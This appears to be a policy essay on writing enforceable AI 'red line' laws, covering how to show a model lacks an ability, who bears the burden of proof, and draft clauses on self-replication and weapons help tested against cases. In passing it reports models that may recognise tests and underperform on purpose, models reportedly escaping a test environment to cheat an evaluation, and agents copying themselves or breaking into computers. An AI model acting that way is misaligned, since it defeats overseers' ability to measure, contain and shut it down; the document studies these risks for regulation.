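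A dispute about guns shows why the power to update a definition matters. After a gunman killed 58 people in Las Vegas in 2017, the federal firearms regulator decided that bump stocks, which help a rifle fire rapidly, turned rifles into illegal machine guns, though it had previously told the public that many bump stocks were legal. Owners had to destroy them or hand them in. In Garland v. Cargill (2024), the Supreme Court held that the statutory definition, which depends on a "single function of the trigger", didn't cover them. The regulator may have been right about the danger, but it had no power to change the definition.

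### Showing that a model lacks an ability

Even a clear and current definition doesn't settle how to prove whether a model meets it. A successful test shows that a model has an ability, but a model that fails may still have it in latent form.

Repeating the test provides only limited assurance. If a model fails 100 independent attempts, the testers can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 3%. At a rate of 3%, it would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in another 100 attempts. The calculation also covers only the methods the testers used, so it would not apply if someone later found better instructions for the model.

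Easy tests can give stronger evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Scholefield and colleagues describe Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for such an ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that can't answer basic biology questions is unlikely to guide anyone through making a virus. This works only while models still fail the tests. When METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, the model did so well that the results couldn't set an upper limit on its abilities. METR still believed that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it wanted more time and information to be confident. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities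 are improving rapidly...* that these abilities were also becoming harder to measure.

Evaluators can also look at what happens after release. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 carried a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research, but thought that Anthropic's report hadn't established this. Part of METR's evidence was that nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field. This is decent evidence for a model that many people use, but it isn't available when a regulator is deciding whether to allow a release.

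METR's October review of another Anthropic report is the clearest example of a reviewer agreeing with a conclusion without accepting the argument for it. Anthropic had judged that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning by pursuing aims that people didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

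The low-risk conclusion therefore depended mostly on a lack of ability, which is hard to prove. One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report lists among its limitations that these capabilities may be stronger, and that models may recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly, and more testing of the same kind might not reveal this.

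The review also had limits as evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues call it relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, although it made no redactions. METR had much more access, including extensive private data, for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research, but didn't give a firm answer.

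More access doesn't necessarily make the evidence clearer to outsiders. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. A court could order a company to disclose such evidence under seal, but the judge would face the same uncertainty with less expertise.

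### Who bears the doubt

Since tests often can't settle whether a model has an ability, the result of a case may depend on who has the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues describe the disagreement about this. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous, and therefore wants tests that would convince the public. A dangerous model could then stay in use until someone found the right test. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". That could cause an honest developer to lose a harmless model because it couldn't prove that the model lacked the ability.

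| Text | Who decides | Who bears the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Test-ban treaty (not in force) | The Executive Council, on whether to inspect | The accusing state |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | A criminal court | The prosecution |
| EU AI Act, on systemic risk | The Commission, subject to the EU's courts | The provider above 10²⁵ operations, the Commission below |
| Draft superintelligence treaty | The agency's Executive Council | The accused state, if training broke the limits without permission |
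| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Safety institutes | Apparently the institutes, which can pause training if risks are unacceptable |
| Anthropic's own policy | Anthropic | Anthropic chooses, and has sometimes applied safeguards when unsure |

The draft superintelligence treaty has a gap in its procedure for judging breaches. A state accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, and the Executive Council can then rule. But the treaty also allows military strikes in an emergency, so the state that wants to attack could be the first to judge the evidence, and complaints about the strike would go through the dispute procedure afterwards.

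How much doubt a government should accept is partly a political choice. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check for secret nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. No expert had calculated either number. The talks on a full ban failed, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Opponents of a ban correctly pointed out that a large underground cavity could muffle an explosion, but how much this mattered depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction.

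Daley expects the same argument over AI, with every imaginable way to cheat becoming a reason to reject an agreement. He suggests that states agree beforehand on which kinds of cheating to test for, have independent teams repeat the tests, and publish the remaining uncertainty. Scientists from many countries spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the test ban's monitoring system. AI would need much shorter cycles of development and testing. Daley proposes monitoring computation, which is easier to observe than a capability.

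Another way to reduce the problem is to regulate what developers do. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that rules can constrain development and deployment in ways that can be verified and independently audited. For example, a law could require a developer to spend a stated number of expert hours trying to draw out an ability, with the model's refusals removed, and to stop if the model passes a stated score. An auditor could check the hours, the method and the score. A developer could comply fully and still miss the ability, so the law would still need to include a power to stop the model if someone discovered the ability later.

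## Two clauses drafted and tested on cases

The two clauses in this section turn red lines on replication and weapons into rules that a court could apply. They are illustrations, not recommended law, and their numbers are invented. Each clause starts as a single sentence, and its wording is revised when it gives the wrong result in a test case.

### Rules for writing definitions

Department of Justice Canada's *Definitions* advises lawyers who draft statutes to define a word only if the law departs from the word's ordinary meaning, and never to force an unnatural meaning onto it. As a bad example, it cites the Canadian Criminal Code's definition of "cattle", which includes horses, pigs and goats. An AI law that defined "copy" to include a completely different model would have the same flaw.

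A definition should also contain no rules of conduct, because readers won't look for them there. LawProse's *Guidelines for Legal Definitions* gives the example of a definition of "labor" that also requires contractors to get a work order before hiring an assistant. A definition shouldn't grant powers either. Under the Canadian manual, "approved container" can be defined as a container approved by the minister only if another section gives the minister the power to approve containers.

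The draft superintelligence treaty from If Anyone Builds It breaks the rule about conduct and evidence. Its definition of superintelligence includes a presumption that anyone who trains above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. This presumption is a rule of evidence with serious consequences, so it belongs in a separate article.

The manuals also distinguish "means", which gives a word's complete meaning, from "includes", which adds to its ordinary meaning. The Commonwealth's *Definitions and Interpretation Provisions* lets a drafter write that "vessel" means a ship or boat and includes a hovercraft, but rejects the combined phrase "means and includes" as confusing.

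The difference matters in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems. It defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, "including" four serious examples, such as gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. The word "including" means that the examples don't limit the definition. A customer-service agent that learned to end calls quickly would also be pursuing an unintended goal, and its company might have to report this to the government within 15 days. Covering such minor cases would be a nuisance in a reporting rule, but much more serious in a criminal ban.

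### A clause on replication

The World Economic Forum group's red line forbids AI systems to copy themselves autonomously. A law has to put the duty on a person, so the simplest version is:

> A person must not operate an AI system that can copy itself.

The phrase "copy itself" covers an agent that makes nightly backups of a company's files, including its own weights. Changing the phrase to "start a running copy of itself" excludes that agent, but the rule still covers a cloud service that adds copies of a model when demand rises.

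The same difficulty arises in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working replica of itself on other machines or clusters without human supervision. In one test, an agent had to keep an online service available while an automated process kept removing running copies of it. The agent reached the "replication" milestone if it added copies to the existing service or set up a separate one.

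Adding copies to the existing service is ordinary scaling, which the operator presumably wants. A separate service is more worrying because the process that was shrinking the original doesn't affect it. Both could run on the same group of computers, so a rule about location wouldn't distinguish them. A rule about whether the copy survives a shutdown would:

> A person must not operate an AI system that can start a copy of itself which the operator's normal shutdown procedure would not stop.

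This version does not cover an agent that hides its weights on a stranger's server without running them. It also does not cover an agent that breaks into a computer and installs a different model there, as some agents did in Palisade's experiments. The clause therefore needs to cover weights placed outside the operator's control and other AI systems that the agent starts.

Both additions are too broad as first drafted. Almost any agent with internet access can upload a public file, so the words about weights would cover most agents that run on open-weight models. One more copy of a public file does little harm, so the clause can be limited to weights that aren't public. The words about other AI systems would cover a programming agent that installs a chatbot for a customer, so they should apply only if the new system continues the agent's own task.

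The clause must also address human help. Suppose an agent prepares a copy but can't start it until an engineer enters a key. A prosecutor might argue that the system can replicate with help. Adding "without human help" would protect the engineer's company, but it might also excuse a criminal whose agent asked for one click before spreading. "Without a step that only a human can carry out" is better because it would still cover the criminal's agent, which could have clicked for itself.

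A criminal can approve the spread of their own agent, so the clause should require advance permission from both the operator and whoever controls the receiving computer, and that permission should cover only a limited number of copies.

For *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had six families of language models write 40 constitutions for an imaginary community of AI agents. One clause let an agent spend at most 2% of its daily computing allocation on self-replication. Anything beyond routine maintenance needed approval from at least 70% of the agents designated as "resource-stewards". The numbers make this clause easier to check than one that requires "explicit approval". But a limit on computing doesn't limit the number of copies that keep running, and the approvers are other AI systems, which could be copies of the agent asking.

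The last element is an exception for safety tests. The AI Kill Switch Act excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing" from the incidents that companies must report. It defines red-teaming partly by its "controlled environment", but doesn't define "other structured testing".

The bill came days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported that the models had left their test environment to cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI could argue that the whole incident happened during structured testing, in which case the bill would not cover the incident that preceded it. An exception for testing should end when the system leaves the test computers.

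With these repairs, the clause reads:

> 1. A person must not knowingly or recklessly operate an AI system that is capable of uncontrolled replication.
>
> 2. An AI system is capable of uncontrolled replication if, as its operator has set it up, it passes the regulator's test for doing either of the following without a step that only a human can carry out:
>
>    (a) starting a copy of itself, or another AI system that carries on its task, which the operator's normal shutdown procedure would not stop;
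>
>    (b) placing its weights, if they are not public, on a computer outside the operator's control.
>
> 3. Section 1 does not apply if a safeguard that the system cannot change limits the actions in section 2 to computers, and to a number of copies, that the operator and whoever controls the computers have approved in writing beforehand.
>
> 4. Section 1 does not apply to a test while the system and all its copies stay on isolated computers and a named supervisor can stop them.
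>
> 5. The regulator must publish the method and passing score of the test in section 2.

Section 2 contains only a definition, while the rule, the exceptions and the regulator's duty have their own sections. Section 5 also specifies who decides what "capable" means. Many of the AI-written constitutions left such questions open. Ricaud and Galushko found that 27 of the constitutions' 86 clauses on terminating an agent required due process or adjudication without naming an adjudicator.

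### A clause on weapons uplift

The campaign's sample red line on weapons, in the Q&A attached to *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, would ban deploying any AI system that helps people develop weapons of mass destruction. It also mentions systems that breach the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, but software can't breach treaties that bind only states. Without that part, the rule could become:

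> A person must not provide an AI system that helps anyone make a biological or chemical weapon.

A company that runs a chemistry tutor would violate this clause if one student in a million used a lesson to make a poison. The clause needs a minimum effect and a baseline, so it could cover only systems that at least double a person's chance of success compared with using the internet. The success rate should also rise by some minimum amount, such as five percentage points, because doubling a chance from one in a million to two in a million hardly matters.

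The clause should also exclude general-purpose AI from the comparison, so that the baseline doesn't rise with each new model. The drawback is that a model may fail even if it is no better than one anyone can already download.

The clause must also specify the user and the task. People with a science degree but no specialist training are a reasonable choice of user, because specialists may not need help and complete beginners may fail however much they get. Trial participants can't be asked to build a weapon, so the regulator has to choose substitute tasks, preferably ones with few peaceful uses. The tasks also have to be hard enough that participants succeed no more than half the time without the system, because a success rate above 50% can't double.

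> A person must not provide an AI system if people with a science degree but no specialist training complete the regulator's weapons tasks at least twice as often with it as without it, and at least five percentage points more often.

A developer could pass this test with a model that refuses every dangerous request, then publish the weights so that anyone can remove the refusals. The trial should therefore exclude any safeguard that a user could easily remove, and it should take place before release. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that if a dangerous model's weights become public and the model is small enough to run on unmonitored computers, stopping people from using it may be effectively impossible. Even if only a limited group had the weights, verifying that nobody had made further copies would be extremely difficult.

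The clause would still stop a company from supplying a capable assistant to a vaccine laboratory. An exception for peaceful purposes solves this if someone checks the customer:

> 1. A person must not knowingly or recklessly provide an AI system that gives substantial weapons help.
>
> 2. An AI system gives substantial weapons help if, in the regulator's trial, people with a science degree but no specialist training complete the weapons tasks at least twice as often with the system as without it, and at least five percentage points more often.
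>
> 3. In the trial, people without the system may use textbooks and the internet but no general-purpose AI. People with the system must use it without any safeguard that a user could remove or get around for less than $10,000.
>
> 4. The regulator must choose the weapons tasks, keep them secret and complete the trial before anyone releases the system.
>
> 5. The regulator may approve a laboratory for medical, protective or other peaceful research. Section 1 does not apply to providing a system only to named staff of an approved laboratory.

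The $10,000 limit replaces vague words such as "easily modified". Inflation and better methods will change what $10,000 can buy, so the regulator would need the power to update the limit.

### The cases

The first six cases in the table test the replication clause, and the other five test the weapons clause.

| Case | Does the clause cover it? | Should it? |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud service starts extra copies of a model when demand rises | No, because the operator's shutdown stops them all | No |
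| An agent told to keep a service running exceeds its instructions by starting a separate copy that survives shutdown | Yes, if the operator knew of the risk or ignored it | Yes |
| A supervised safety test on isolated computers | No | No |
| A careful safety test whose isolation unexpectedly fails | Yes | Probably not |
| A downloaded open-weight model that nobody is running | No | No |
| A hobbyist's open-weight agent that can rent servers with a saved credit card | Probably, though a hobbyist unaware of the risk isn't guilty | Usually not |
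| An approved vaccine laboratory's assistant | No | No |
| The same assistant in a small laboratory without approval | Yes | No |
| A chemistry tutor that adds little on the weapons tasks | No | No |
| A narrow biological design tool that only specialists can use | No | Yes, if it can design dangerous pathogens |
| A general-purpose model with its safeguards removed, which triples success from 5% to 15% | Yes | Yes |

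### The cases that stay wrong

The hobbyist's agent is covered because the clause concerns what a system could do. If the clause applied only after an agent had copied itself, it wouldn't cover the hobbyist, but it would no longer prevent the first escape. An exemption for small models wouldn't work either, since the model that spread across four countries in Palisade's demonstration runs on a single chip. A better compromise might be to put the duty on companies that sell agent software, for example by requiring a spending limit that the agent can't change, although this would miss people who write their own agents.

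The failed safety test is a problem because the testers know that their system might replicate. Once the isolation fails, they lose the exception and are knowingly operating a forbidden system, however careful they were. That would discourage useful tests. The law could excuse testers who took all reasonable precautions, but a company that left a test connected to the internet by mistake would then argue that its precautions were reasonable. Allowing that argument seems acceptable when the penalty is prison, provided the company must still report the escape and stop the system.

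The design tool falls outside the weapons clause because people without specialist training can't use it well. Adding specialists to the trial wouldn't help much, because their success rate may already be too high to double. The regulator could instead test the tool's designs directly, but the ability to design viruses may also be useful for vaccines and gene therapy. A lower threshold for such tools would therefore put many ordinary research programs under the ban, or at least under the approval system.

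Letting the small laboratory state its own peaceful purpose instead of waiting for approval would solve its problem, but a terrorist could make the same statement. Faster approval, or letting a university vouch for its laboratories, would reduce the problem and keep the check. Any such check still depends on the honesty of the staff who pass it.

### A definition based on intent and capability

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, published a broader definition in January. They object to using training compute to decide which systems are dangerous, and propose to define "AI weaponization" directly. Their definition starts from the "intentional employment or objective immediate capability" of an AI system and applies this to three kinds of effect:

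- causing physical, digital or psychological harm
- creating an asymmetric advantage in conflict, such as letting a smaller force neutralise a larger one
- materially facilitating either of these, by reducing the skill, time or resources needed

The intent clause separates a terrorist group's misuse of AI from a researcher's legitimate study of toxicology. Because intent is hard to prove, the capability clause covers a system that can design new pathogens, whatever its developer intended.

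The two parts are joined by "or", though, so the toxicologist's model has the forbidden capability if it can design new poisons, whatever the researcher intends. Gupta and Reddie want to leave room for legitimate dual-use research, but the definition contains no exception for peaceful purposes.

The explanation of the definition does limit the capability to harmful effects that are immediate or achievable with "low-resource modifications". A model that monitors crops doesn't count if it would need substantial retraining to find military targets. This limit is sensible, but the definition itself includes the word "immediate" and not the second condition. A court might read "immediate" more narrowly and exclude a model that needs even a low-resource modification.

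| Weapons case | Does the weaponisation definition cover it? |
|---|---|
| Vaccine laboratory's assistant, with or without approval | Probably, if it can design pathogens or greatly speeds up the work |
| Chemistry tutor | Probably not, but "materially" has no number |
| Narrow biological design tool | Yes, if it can design dangerous pathogens |
| General-purpose model with its safeguards removed | Yes, if it materially helps with weapons |

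The definition handles the design tool better than the illustrative clause does, because it depends on what the tool can do, not on how much the tool helps one kind of user. It handles the vaccine laboratory worse. It also covers much more than either clause, since an army's logistics software could create an asymmetric advantage without directly harming anyone.

This breadth is less of a problem for export controls and disclosure rules, the main uses Gupta and Reddie have in mind. They would have a government standards body design tests of what systems can do, independently of the companies, and update the controls as the results change. They distinguish these tests from tests of knowledge, because a model may correctly answer questions about dangerous chemicals without being able to design a workable way to make them.

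Calling the result "weaponization" could still prejudge the legal question. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) makes a similar objection to a definition of autonomous weapons under which any use of them would be illegal. It argues that such a definition isn't neutral and doesn't help people debate what the law should allow. It recommends a base definition that covers the essential features, with modules added for particular purposes.

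The same structure would suit both illustrative clauses: section 2 of each could serve as the base definition for a reporting duty, a licence or a ban, and each law could add its own exceptions. A legislature could then start with a reporting duty, see which systems the definition covers in practice, and correct it before anyone can be imprisoned under it.
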